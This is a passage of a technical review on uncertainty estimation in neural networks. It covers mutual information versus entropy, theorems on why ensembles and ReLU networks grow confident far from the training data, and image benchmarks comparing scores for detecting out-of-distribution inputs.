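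If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean of p, and h(p) is the variance of p. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the log loss, the best answer is p itself, and h(p) is the entropy of p. People making different decisions should therefore use different measures, and the choice is not arbitrary once they specify the loss.

The next step is to ask how much of h(p) new data would remove. That depends on which data arrive, so the answer must include a policy for collecting them:

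reducible part = h(current prediction) − expected h(prediction after unlimited data under that policy).

The reducible part of a model's uncertainty is the reduction expected from unlimited new data, and the rest is irreducible. This split works for any learning method, including an ensemble. Mutual information, however, equals the expected reduction only for a model with random parameters and exact Bayesian updating. Because nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction that a realistic amount of new data would bring.

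They measure the quality of a prediction separately, against an outside reference. Suppose a model assigns 0.99 to A and the label is a fair coin toss. The model's uncertainty is 0.056 and the entropy of the data is 0.693. The model's expected log loss is 2.308, which is 1.614 more than the entropy of the data. No one could compute the last three numbers from the model alone.

This framework removes the ambiguity, but it provides no single measure of epistemic uncertainty that someone could compute from an ensemble, because the result depends on the loss and the plan for collecting data.

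The division also depends on the model. A coin toss is a matter of chance in a model that contains only heads and tails, but part of that uncertainty becomes missing knowledge if the model includes the coin's speed and spin. Young, whose theorems the next part discusses, credits this point to a 2009 paper by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in *Structural Safety*.

Alamri and colleagues find that ensemble disagreement can count as epistemic or aleatoric depending on what is deployed, even though its formula and value stay the same. If someone plans to deploy one member but has not decided which, the disagreement is uncertainty about that choice, which people usually call epistemic. If they deploy the averaged prediction, as deep ensembles do, there is no choice to make, and the disagreement is part of the entropy of a single prediction, which people usually call aleatoric.

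### Missing knowledge that training data cannot supply

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information (MI). *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses a problem with two possible inputs, X = 0 and X = 1. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its value never changes. At X = 0, each label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. At X = 1, the label always equals J. All the training data come from X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1.

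1. Training labels look the same whether J is 0 or 1, so they carry no information about it. After any number of examples, the two values are still equally likely.
2. The average prediction at X = 1 is therefore 0.5 for each label, and total entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats.
3. Anyone who knew J would know the label, so average entropy is zero.
4. MI is the difference, 0.693, however many training examples arrive.
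5. A single label observed at X = 1 reveals J, and MI drops to zero.

Young's non-partition theorem combines these results. It states that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, and that no amount of further training data reduces it, but one observation from elsewhere removes it. Dividing uncertainty into chance and what training data can remove therefore leaves this kind out.

The same example proves the inconsistency theorem, which is that no way of classifying uncertainty can make epistemic uncertainty, in every case, both equal to MI and the part that vanishes with more training data. If epistemic uncertainty is MI, all 0.693 nats are epistemic. But none of them vanish with more data, so they would also have to be aleatoric, and the average entropy is zero.

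OOD inputs often pose the same problem as this example. More photographs of cats and dogs will not teach a network how to label chest X-rays, but a few labelled X-rays might. The example is the opposite of D'Angelo and Henning's, in which the two functions differ at every input, so enough training data identified the right one and MI fell to zero everywhere. The two possibilities here agree wherever there are training data, so more of the same data cannot show which is right.

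The contradiction is exact only if training data never include the other region. Suppose a share η of training inputs come from X = 1. The chance that n examples include none of them is (1 − η)ⁿ, so the expected MI is 0.693 × (1 − η)ⁿ. If one input in a thousand comes from X = 1, the expected MI is still 0.627 after 100 examples but only about 0.00003 after 10,000. Young proves that any overlap also makes MI shrink when labels are noisy, but the number of examples needed to shrink it grows in proportion to 1/η. So even where the definition holds in theory, it fails in practice when such inputs are rare and the training set is limited.

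Extra data can even increase MI. Let J and the target label be independent fair bits, and let a sensor report only whether they differ. Before the report, knowing J would not help to predict the label, so MI is zero. After the report, knowing J would settle the label, so MI is 0.693. Young's general formula for the effect of a new observation Z, given the data so far, is

reduction in MI = (information Z gives about J) − (information Z would give about J if the target label were already known).

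When the training data carry no information about J, the first term is zero and adding more data can only raise MI or leave it unchanged. In a Gaussian-process example where the hidden variable affects the function only outside the training range, MI at a point just outside that range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples. The rise is small, but MI is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which people define by its tendency to fall as data are added.

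### Which data count?

The natural reply is that uncertainty is "reducible" if some data could in principle reduce it, even if more of the same data would not. An observation at X = 1 would count as such data.

Young considers this reply and accepts its substance, but points out that it changes the definition. Whether uncertainty is reducible now depends on which observations are allowed. If any observation at all is allowed, the contradiction disappears, because epistemic uncertainty is then simply whatever knowledge of J would remove, and that is MI. If only further training data are allowed, the contradiction stands. Young therefore proposes three kinds of uncertainty:

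- aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the hidden variable were known
- sample-reducible uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove
- mechanism-reducible uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove.

Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition already allows for this distinction because it includes a policy for collecting data. The reducible part of the uncertainty about X = 1 is zero if the policy samples only X = 0, and all 0.693 nats if it also samples X = 1.

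Young argues that even those who say nobody held the narrow definition use methods that rely on it. Some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind. Researchers validate measures of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the measured uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one popular method builds this shrinkage into its formula. Young's criticism of this kind of validation is fair. For example, the fall in ensemble MI on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images concerns only uncertainty that more photographs of the same kind can remove.

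### Which objections matter for detection

Mutual information could still be a good score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs even if it is wrongly labeled epistemic uncertainty and its values are inaccurate, because the score only has to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

Young's contradiction is not a problem by this standard. In the two-region problem, total entropy cannot distinguish the two inputs, because the average prediction is 0.5 at both and the entropy is therefore 0.693 at both. The exact MI does separate them, since it is zero at X = 0, where knowing J would not help, and 0.693 at X = 1. Training data cannot reduce the MI at X = 1, which is a reason to flag that input. The example therefore supports using exact MI as a detector, although Young also proves that the disagreement of trained networks need not track exact MI.

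The confusion over words is mostly harmless because a score can be useful without measuring what its name suggests. Bickford Smith and colleagues report a parallel case from their active learning experiments, where total entropy was a better estimate of the long-run drop in entropy than mutual information (MI), yet choosing examples by MI gave more accurate models. They suggest that MI works there because it tracks what the model would learn about its parameters from the next label.

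The objection about ignorance is more serious because it affects the order of the scores. Suppose five members assign 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to class A for an OOD input. Their MI is 0.180. For an ID input, four members assign 0.99 and the fifth mistakenly assigns 0.01. Their MI is 0.453, so a detector based on MI ranks the ID input as more suspicious. Variance also gives the wrong order, with 0.08 for the OOD input and 0.154 for the ID input. Total entropy gives the right order, with 0.693 for the OOD input and 0.509 for the ID input. Experiments are needed to determine how often such cases arise.

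Doubts about average entropy also apply to MI, which is total entropy minus average entropy. The subtraction is harmless only if average entropy stays the same on OOD inputs, as Kendall and Gal's claim implies. Wimmer and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showing them random polygons. In the deep ensemble, average entropy and MI both rose, so MI left out part of the evidence that the polygons were unfamiliar. Subtracting average entropy still helps with ambiguous ID inputs, which rightly have high average entropy, so whether MI or total entropy detects OOD inputs better depends on the mix of inputs.

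## Proofs about ensemble behaviour far from the training data

Exact mutual information can be high on unfamiliar inputs, but a detector has to use the disagreement among trained networks instead. Several theorems describe this disagreement in simplified settings. Their conclusions vary because whether the members agree on a distant input depends largely on its direction from the training data.

### Why a single network becomes certain

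Most of the proofs concern ReLU networks. Because the ReLU activation changes only negative values, which it sets to zero, each hidden unit is either on or off for any given input. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies the input by fixed numbers and adds constants. Its outputs before the softmax, the logits, are then

f(x) = Vx + a,

where the matrix V has one row per class and one column per input feature. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on–off patterns, so it divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a.

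In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) follow an input as it moves in a straight line away from the origin.

1. Each region is convex, because it consists of the points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each hidden unit. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot return to it.
2. Since there are only finitely many regions, the moving input must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
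3. Inside that region, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and any other grows in proportion to distance.
4. The softmax turns a gap of g into odds of eᵍ to 1, so the probability of the fastest-growing class approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two rows of V are identical in any region. A small network can violate this condition. Its input x is a single number, its logit for class A is 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x), and its logit for class B is always 0. Above x = 1, both hidden units are on and the logit for A is x − 2, so the probability of A is 0.73 at x = 3 and 0.99995 at x = 12. Below x = 0, both units are off and the two rows of V are both zero, so the probability stays at 0.5 however negative x becomes. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless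 its output is constant.

The result also covers convolutional and residual networks and several kinds of pooling. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant, so the effect still occurs, but at a greater distance.

Images need separate treatment because pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The results are no longer valid images, so they also forced the pixel values back into the permitted range and counted how many images still received a probability above 95% for some class. They compared ordinary training with a version that penalises confidence on noise images and on images close to them.

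| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Above 95% in valid range, ordinary | Median factor, modified | Above 95% in valid range, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

Ordinary networks can be almost certain about valid images that contain only altered noise. The modified training greatly reduced this overconfidence within the valid range, but outside it, scaling an input by some factor always produced high confidence, as the theorem predicts.

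RBF networks behave differently. Their logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from each training point, and Hein and colleagues also prove that these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. Every member of an ensemble of RBF networks would therefore approach the same uniform prediction. Total entropy would approach its maximum, which would help detect these inputs, but MI would approach zero and miss them.

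### What happens to the scores of an ensemble

The theorem for single networks does not establish whether several networks become certain of the same class. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the analysis to ensembles, with medical records in mind. They scale one feature of an input without limit and hold the others fixed, as if one of a patient's measurements became more and more extreme. The input eventually enters each member's own final region, where Ulmer and Cinà assume that the member's matrix V has no zero entries.

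Under these conditions, they prove that four scores converge to fixed values:

- the highest class probability
- the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over classes
- total entropy
- MI.

Each member's prediction converges as the factor grows, so any score that depends continuously on the predictions also converges.

A zero entry in V means that one logit does not depend on one feature. In one of Ulmer and Cinà's plots, about 6.3% of the points had a matrix with a zero entry, all in a single outer region. Their proof requires V to have no zero entries so that every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. The scores would converge even without this condition, because every logit along this path is eventually a linear function of the factor. The classes whose logits grow fastest then share all the probability, in proportions that no longer change.

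Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, because the models extend their level of certainty from seen to unseen data. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that uncertainty settles at a fixed level far from the training data but not that this level is low. They wanted a detector whose uncertainty keeps rising as inputs move away, which MI cannot provide because with two classes it cannot exceed 0.693 nats. But a detector only needs the final level to be above its threshold. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how that level depends on the diversity of the members, and they accept that a diverse ensemble could in theory succeed.

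If, for each member, one logit grows faster than all the others, that member's probability for the corresponding class approaches 1. Average entropy then falls to zero, so MI and total entropy both approach the entropy of the members' votes. With five members and two classes, MI can approach only three values: 0 if the vote is unanimous, 0.500 if it is four to one, and 0.673 if it is three to two.

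Far enough from the training data, MI and total entropy are therefore the same score, so it makes no difference which one a detector uses there. If the members of such an ensemble agree on a very distant input, they also do so with high confidence.

### When the final level is zero

Take four members that are simply linear, with two features and two classes. The logit in favour of class A is

x₁ + b·x₂,

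where b is 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 for the four members. Ensembles like this could arise if the training inputs varied mostly in x₁, so that the data fixed the first weight and said little about the second.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Members' logits | Members' probabilities for A | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.525, 0.475, 0.525, 0.475 | 0.001 |
| (100, 0) | 100, 100, 100, 100 | all about 1 | about 0 |
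| (0, 100) | 10, −10, 10, −10 | 0.99995 or 0.00005 | 0.693 |

MI is almost zero at (100, 0) and almost at its maximum at (0, 100), although both inputs are equally far from the origin. The members satisfy Ulmer and Cinà's conditions in both directions. MI converges to zero as x₁ grows with x₂ fixed at 1, and to 0.693 as x₂ grows with x₁ fixed at 1.

The members predict different classes only where |x₂| is more than ten times |x₁|, which is within 5.7 degrees of the vertical axis, or about 6% of all directions. In the other 94%, MI falls to zero with distance, and the probability that each member assigns to the same class approaches 1.

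If b were zero for all four members, their predictions would not depend on x₂, so no score based on those predictions could reveal an extreme value of it. Whether that is a fault depends on the feature. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues illustrate this in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) with a label that depends only on the sign of x₁ and an input whose x₂ is wildly abnormal. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want a warning, but if it is a distant planet's surface temperature, the model is right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so an ensemble cannot use them to distinguish the two.

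### Ensembles on two half-moons

The half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents, has only two features, so a plot can show the score at every point and make such patterns visible.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues plotted the total entropy of a deep ensemble on these data. It was high only along the boundary between the classes, and low even far from both crescents. MI cannot exceed total entropy, so it must have been low there too, which makes this a case of confident agreement. To encourage diverse members, the team had left out the usual penalty on large weights, but the members still generalised in nearly the same way, with a diagonal line separating the top left from the bottom right. Gaussian processes, by contrast, can be uncertain everywhere away from the crescents.

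Two later papers report the same pattern. Mukhoti and colleagues, who include van Amersfoort, used a three-member ensemble on the half-moons data and also attribute its behaviour to the simplicity of the data. The other paper is *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024). All three papers use the plot to promote single-network alternatives to ensembles, and a dataset on which ensembles fail favours those alternatives. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that ensembles did better than their own method at telling CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers. They suspect that more complex data allow members to differ more while still fitting the labels.

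Ulmer and Cinà also compared kinds of ensemble in their plots. They trained on 500 points, and each ensemble member had three hidden layers of 25 units. A single network had large regions of constant certainty that extended outwards indefinitely. With dropout, MI was lowest around the crescents, but a tube of low MI also extended into regions with no data. A plain ensemble reduced this effect, and an anchored ensemble, which penalises each member for moving away from its own random draw of weights, almost removed it.

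This ordering fits the idea that the final level of MI depends on how much the members differ, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one toy dataset, and the paper gives the range of its MI plots as 4 to 5, which is impossible with two classes. The plots can at best show where MI was higher or lower.

### Spreading the weights in every direction

In the linear example, MI vanishes along x₁ because all four members have identical first weights. A distribution over the weights with spread in every direction would avoid this. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves, for two classes, that if the weights have a Gaussian distribution, confidence far from the data approaches a limit below 1. The covariance sets that limit, and it can be enough to give only the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution.

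To see why, suppose the logit is linear in some direction, rising by m per unit of distance on average, with a standard deviation of s between networks. The average logit and its spread both grow in proportion to distance, so the share of networks that predict the favoured class approaches Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is twice s, the share approaches 97.7% and MI approaches 0.109. If m is ten times s, only about one network in 10²³ predicts the other class, so the limit is below 1 but indistinguishable from it in practice.

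The problem is worse with a small ensemble. Even when m is twice s, five randomly drawn networks would all predict the favoured class 89% of the time, and in those cases their MI would approach zero.

A stronger guarantee requires the spread to grow faster than the average. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, observe that the variance of an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network grows with the square of distance, but that with infinitely many ReLU features it grows with the cube. They add such features to an already trained Bayesian network, which then becomes maximally uncertain far from the data and predicts as well as before near it. Networks drawn from a model like this would split evenly between two classes far from the data, so MI would approach 0.693 in every direction. Ordinary deep ensembles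 have no such guarantee, because nothing in their training controls how the spread of their weights compares with the average.

### Disagreement that training removes

The theorems so far compare inputs at different distances. Young instead compares the measured disagreement with the exact MI at one input, and proves that they need not match in either of two opposite settings.

The collapse theorem concerns disagreement that vanishes although the missing knowledge remains. It has three assumptions:

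- The networks can represent the correct Bayesian prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low expected log loss.
- With enough training, every member converges to that prediction, whatever its random seed.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members are identical. MI qualifies.

If every member of an ensemble of any size converges to the same prediction, their disagreement converges to zero. The exact mutual information is a property of the problem, so it does not change during training.

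Young tested this on a noisy version of the two-region problem. The training data carry no information about the hidden bit that governs labels in the other region, and each label there matches the bit 90% of the time. The exact MI is therefore 0.368 nats, which is the total entropy of 0.693 minus the noise entropy of 0.325.

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, giving each network 12 random bits that stood for the uninformative training data and asking it to predict a label from the other region. The hidden bit changed from task to task. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, the measured MI averaged 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the exact value stayed at 0.3681.

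The best prediction for every task is a probability of 0.5, and all the networks learned it. Among samples from the true posterior, half would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, which gives an average of 0.5 and an MI of 0.368. The trained members each predict about 0.5 instead, so they show almost no disagreement. Their total entropy is still about 0.693, so a detector based on total entropy would still detect that the label is uncertain.

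This setting differs greatly from that of a deep ensemble trained once on photographs. Young's networks trained on a great many tasks with different hidden bits, using labels from the region where they were later tested. That resembles meta-learning, where a network learns to make predictions from small datasets given as input. An ordinary ensemble trains on one dataset with no labels from the test region, so training does not push its members' predictions towards 0.5 there.

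For an ordinary ensemble, the assumption that all members converge to the same prediction is plausible mainly on ID inputs, where convergence is desirable because it keeps MI low on ambiguous digits. The theorem becomes a practical worry if a model trains on so many sources that few inputs fall outside its training distribution, but the sources label similar inputs differently.

### Disagreement left over from initialisation

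Young's inflation theorem covers a case much closer to the usual one, in which a model trains on a single dataset that it can fit perfectly in many ways. The model is linear, f(x) = w·x, with more weights than training examples, and the targets contain no noise. Training starts from random weights with standard deviation α and uses gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps.

1. The gradient of the squared error is always a weighted sum of the training inputs.
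2. Training can therefore change the weights only within the span of those inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums.
3. Within the span, every member reaches the same weights, because all of them fit the same targets exactly.
4. Outside the span, each member keeps its random initial weights.

Let r be the length of the part of a new input that lies outside the span. The variance of the members' predictions is then

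α²r².

In an experiment with 60 weights and 20 training examples, ensembles of 256 members matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%, for initial scales from about 0.03 to 10.

The four linear members from earlier are an instance of this. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0) and its target is 1. Training sets the first weight to 1 in every member and leaves the second at its initial value. If the initial values happen to be 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, the outputs are exactly the logits in the example. (With log loss the first weight would keep growing, but the second would still not move.)

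The ensemble therefore has zero variance on any input inside the span, however far it is from the training data, even if it is a training input multiplied by a million. Every input in the span is a weighted sum of training inputs, so every member predicts the same weighted sum of their targets.

New ID inputs usually lie partly outside the span of the training inputs. If the model has 60 weights and 20 training examples, and the inputs have no preferred direction, an average of two-thirds of a new input's squared length lies outside the span. A detector based on variance would therefore give an ordinary new input a higher OOD score than an extremely large input inside the span.

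Young emphasises a different problem, which is that the ensemble's variance depends on α. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is τ²r². The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small because practitioners choose α only to make training work. Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than the missing knowledge.

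That conclusion holds for the size of the variance but is too strong for detection. The factor is the same for every input, so it changes neither the order of the scores nor the AUROC, and a threshold set on ID inputs would scale with it. Under this prior, the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the true posterior does, but the rankings would differ if the prior allowed some weights to vary more than others.

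Practical training departs from the theorem in ways that can reduce or increase disagreement. In the linear model, the standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero would gradually erase the initial weights outside the span and the disagreement they cause. Early stopping tends to increase disagreement, because members that have not finished fitting the data can still differ within the span. Young suggests, but does not prove, that practical ensembles fall somewhere between the two theorems.

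Deep networks are also not linear in their inputs, so the calculation carries over exactly only to an ensemble of linear output layers that share one fixed set of features (the values that earlier layers compute from the input). The relevant span is then that of the training features. If the earlier layers discard whatever makes an OOD input unusual, its features can lie in this span even though the input looks nothing like the training data.

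Van Amersfoort and colleagues call the extreme case, in which OOD inputs receive the same features as ID ones, feature collapse. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation* found something close to this on the half-moons dataset, where an ordinary network mapped both classes and the OOD points onto a single line, with OOD points on top of training data. The members of a real deep ensemble each learn their own features, so they could still disagree about such a point unless they all discard the same information.

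## Image benchmarks that compare disagreement with other scores

The theorems describe simplified networks, and the half-moons plots come from a problem with two features. To test whether disagreement detects unfamiliar photographs, researchers train an ensemble, compute several scores for the same images and compare how well each score separates ID from OOD. The two obvious baselines for MI are the entropy of a single network, which needs no ensemble, and the total entropy of the same ensemble, which needs no extra networks.

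### Five networks and nine OOD datasets

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made both comparisons. They trained five ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional network, on photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Their average error rate was 19.0%, and the ensemble's was 16.3%.

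They then collected nine OOD datasets whose classes do not overlap with the 200:

- Near-ImageNet-200, which contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes
- Caltech-45, Openimage-O and iNaturalist, which contain photographs of other objects, plants and animals
- Textures, which contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns
- Colorectal and Colonoscopy, which contain tissue slides and video frames from bowel examinations
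- Noise, which contains random pixels at varying contrast and resolution
- ImageNet-O, which contains images that its makers picked because a trained ResNet classified them confidently.

Besides the entropies and MI, Xia and Bouganis tried the energy score, which uses the logits v instead of the probabilities:

energy = −log Σ exp(vₖ),

where the sum runs over the classes. The largest logit dominates the sum, so energy is low when some logit is large, and high energy counts as a sign that the input is OOD. The softmax discards part of this information. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −3, namely 0.993 and 0.007, but the energies are about −10 and −2.

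The table gives averages over the nine datasets. The single-network rows are also averages over the five networks.

| Score | Networks | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 85.98% | 62.12% |
| Energy | 1 | 88.56% | 47.71% |
| Total entropy | 5 | 88.21% | 57.97% |
| Average entropy | 5 | 88.07% | 57.48% |
| MI | 5 | 83.46% | 78.84% |
| Energy, averaged over members | 5 | 90.16% | 43.38% |

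MI came last on both metrics. On average, the entropy of a single network performed better than the MI of all five. The size of the gap varies by dataset, as the FPR@95 for four of them shows.

| OOD dataset | Entropy, one network | Total entropy | Average entropy | MI | Averaged energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 82.33% | 80.85% | 80.40% | 84.18% | 80.47% |
| Caltech-45 | 63.96% | 60.04% | 59.31% | 79.36% | 48.23% |
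| Openimage-O | 70.76% | 67.75% | 66.50% | 78.40% | 57.44% |
| iNaturalist | 59.22% | 57.19% | 52.31% | 90.05% | 40.14% |

Every score does badly on near-OOD images, and the choice of score makes little difference. The choice matters a great deal on iNaturalist, where MI accepts 90.05% of OOD images, barely better than the 95% that random scores would accept at this threshold.

Yet MI has a fair AUROC on iNaturalist, 81.97%. The two figures are compatible if most ID images have an MI near zero. An OOD image with a moderate MI then outranks most ID images, which raises the AUROC, but it still falls below the few ID images with the highest MI, which determine the threshold.

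Xia and Bouganis note that Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales had already found MI to be inferior at ImageNet scale in 2021. The later paper adds an explanation.

### Members that are already in doubt

Xia and Bouganis argue that members seldom disagree strongly unless each of them is confident. On most of the OOD datasets, the members were doubtful individually, so average entropy was high and MI stayed fairly low. (The paper's text describes average entropy as "much lower on OOD data", which must be a slip, because the argument needs it to be higher and average entropy could not otherwise detect OOD images so well.)

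The ensemble members were each uncertain about these images but agreed with one another, so average entropy carried most of the evidence that an image was unfamiliar. MI did badly because it leaves average entropy out. This result conflicts with the usual reading of the decomposition, which treats average entropy as the aleatoric part that a detector should remove.

With two classes, high average entropy would force MI to be low. Total entropy cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so an average entropy of 0.6 leaves at most 0.093 for MI. With 200 classes, MI can be high even when every member is uncertain. If five members each spread their probability evenly over 40 classes, with no class in common, average entropy is ln 40 (3.69), total entropy is ln 200 (5.30), and MI is ln 5 (1.61), the maximum for five members. Uncertain members could therefore have disagreed strongly on these images, but they mostly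 didn't, presumably because each member, given a photograph of an unfamiliar bird, divides its probability among much the same familiar birds.

Xia and Bouganis also checked whether MI adds anything once average entropy is known. They plotted the distribution of MI at each level of average entropy, and it looked much the same for ID and OOD images. Textures was a partial exception, where MI was slightly higher for OOD images than for ID images with the same average entropy, and total entropy did better than average entropy. Overall, MI varied much less than average entropy, which explains why total entropy and average entropy have almost the same results in the table.

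ImageNet-O is the exception, since MI performed best on it. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this is due to how its makers chose the images. An image that makes one ResNet confident tends to make other ResNets confident too, but not necessarily about the same class, which gives a high MI. They mention a similar case in machine translation, where disagreement revealed models that were confidently copying unfamiliar sentences instead of translating them.

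So MI can catch something that entropy misses, but how often this matters depends on how many OOD inputs make the ensemble members confident. Building ImageNet-O required searching for such images, and they were evidently too rare in the other datasets for MI to do well.

The experiment uses one architecture and one training set. The paper gives the spread across the five single networks, but it tests only one ensemble, so differences of half a point, such as the one between total and average entropy, mean little. The gap between MI and the other scores is much larger.

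### Ensembles as averaged detectors

The ensemble's entropy beat a single network's even though disagreement did not help. Xia and Bouganis propose that this is because an ensemble is simply a group of detectors that make different mistakes.

Suppose two ensemble members both give an ID image an entropy of 0.8. Their entropies are 0.4 and 1.6 on one OOD image, and 1.6 and 0.4 on another. Each member wrongly ranks one OOD image below the ID image, but their average entropy is 1.0 on both OOD images, so the average correctly ranks both above the ID image.

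To make this formal, they turn any score U into a probability that the input is OOD, aU + b, with a and b chosen to keep it between 0 and 1. Averaging U over the members then averages these probabilities. Because the log loss is convex, the loss of the averaged detector cannot exceed the members' average loss:

−log[(1/M) Σₘ Pₘ] ≤ (1/M) Σₘ (−log Pₘ),

where Pₘ is the probability that member m gives to the correct answer, ID or OOD. This guarantees an improvement in log loss over the average member. It does not guarantee a higher AUROC, which the experiments have to show.

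Diversity still matters on this account because averaging benefits when members differ in how uncertain they are about an image. MI instead measures how much they disagree about its label. If two members split their probability in the same proportions but among different classes, their MI is high but their entropies are identical, so averaging the entropies gains nothing.

If the explanation is right, a better score should improve in the same way, and averaging the members' energies did raise the AUROC from 88.56% to 90.16%. But a single network's energy had already done better on average than the total entropy of all five, so on this benchmark choosing a better score helped more than training four more networks. On Near-ImageNet-200, a single network's AUROC was lower with energy (75.96%) than with entropy (78.18%).

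### Does disagreement add anything on shifted images?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea before Xia and Bouganis did, and on more architectures. They trained ensembles with ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Their test sets contained the same classes as the training data. Some were newly collected by the original procedure, one took its images from a different source, and others contained images altered with blur, fog or similar damage.

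They measured a prediction's uncertainty by

U(p) = 1 − Σ p(y)²,

which is the probability that two labels drawn independently from p would differ. With this measure, the uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction splits much as entropy does:

U(q) = variance of the members' predictions + average U(pₘ),

where the variance is summed over classes. The variance plays the part of MI.

Variance was higher on shifted images than on ID ones, the result people usually cite in favour of disagreement. Abe and colleagues then compared only images with the same average single-model uncertainty. In every combination of architecture and dataset, the remaining difference in expected variance was either only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

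This has a strong consequence for detection. Write u for average single-model uncertainty and v for disagreement. If v has the same distribution for ID and OOD images at every level of u, then

p_OOD(u, v) / p_ID(u, v) = p_OOD(u) / p_ID(u).

The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio on the left. That ratio doesn't depend on v, so no detector that uses both u and v could beat the best one that uses u alone. Disagreement would still rise on unfamiliar images, but only because each member would be less certain.

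Real distributions match only approximately, and testing on images from familiar classes is different from testing on images from new ones. But Xia and Bouganis found nearly the same pattern with new classes, so the two papers support each other. Textures and ImageNet-O are exceptions to the pattern.

Abe and colleagues also ask what disagreement does measure, if not unfamiliarity. The Brier score is the squared distance between a prediction and the correct label, so lower is better. For any image, whatever its label,

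average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = variance.

Variance is therefore the improvement that comes from averaging, on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network improved on a small one by similar amounts on the same images. They conclude that a suitably chosen larger network can match an ensemble's benefits. (How size affects disagreement itself is a separate matter.)

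### A favourable result with fine-tuned transformers

Two papers from 2026 seem to point the other way. The first is Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, who wanted ensembles that cost little more to store than one network. They start from a pretrained network and factor each weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V hold fixed directions and Σ holds the singular values, which set how strongly each direction counts. All members share U and V. Each has its own Σ, its own bias terms and its own output layer. The members start about 1% apart, and training drives them further apart.

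The main OOD test used four members trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Both contain small photographs of everyday things, so this is near OOD. The AUROC was 76.6% for a single network, 79.2% for a deep ensemble and 81.6% for the singular value ensemble. The score was the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, so none of these figures measures disagreement.

Turkoglu and colleagues report MI separately, for a single run.

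| Ensemble | Score | AUROC | FPR@95 | Mean on ID images | Mean on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Total entropy | 81.9% | 56.7% | 0.451 | 1.247 |
| Deep | MI | 82.5% | 57.0% | 0.110 | 0.354 |
| Singular value | Total entropy | 83.9% | 56.5% | 0.578 | 1.728 |
| Singular value | MI | 82.7% | 58.6% | 0.007 | 0.026 |

They describe MI as the more informative score for OOD detection, but the table supports this only weakly. For the deep ensemble, MI has a slightly higher AUROC than total entropy but a slightly worse FPR@95. For their own method, total entropy is better on both metrics. The results come from one run, which is not enough to show that a difference of 0.6 points is real.

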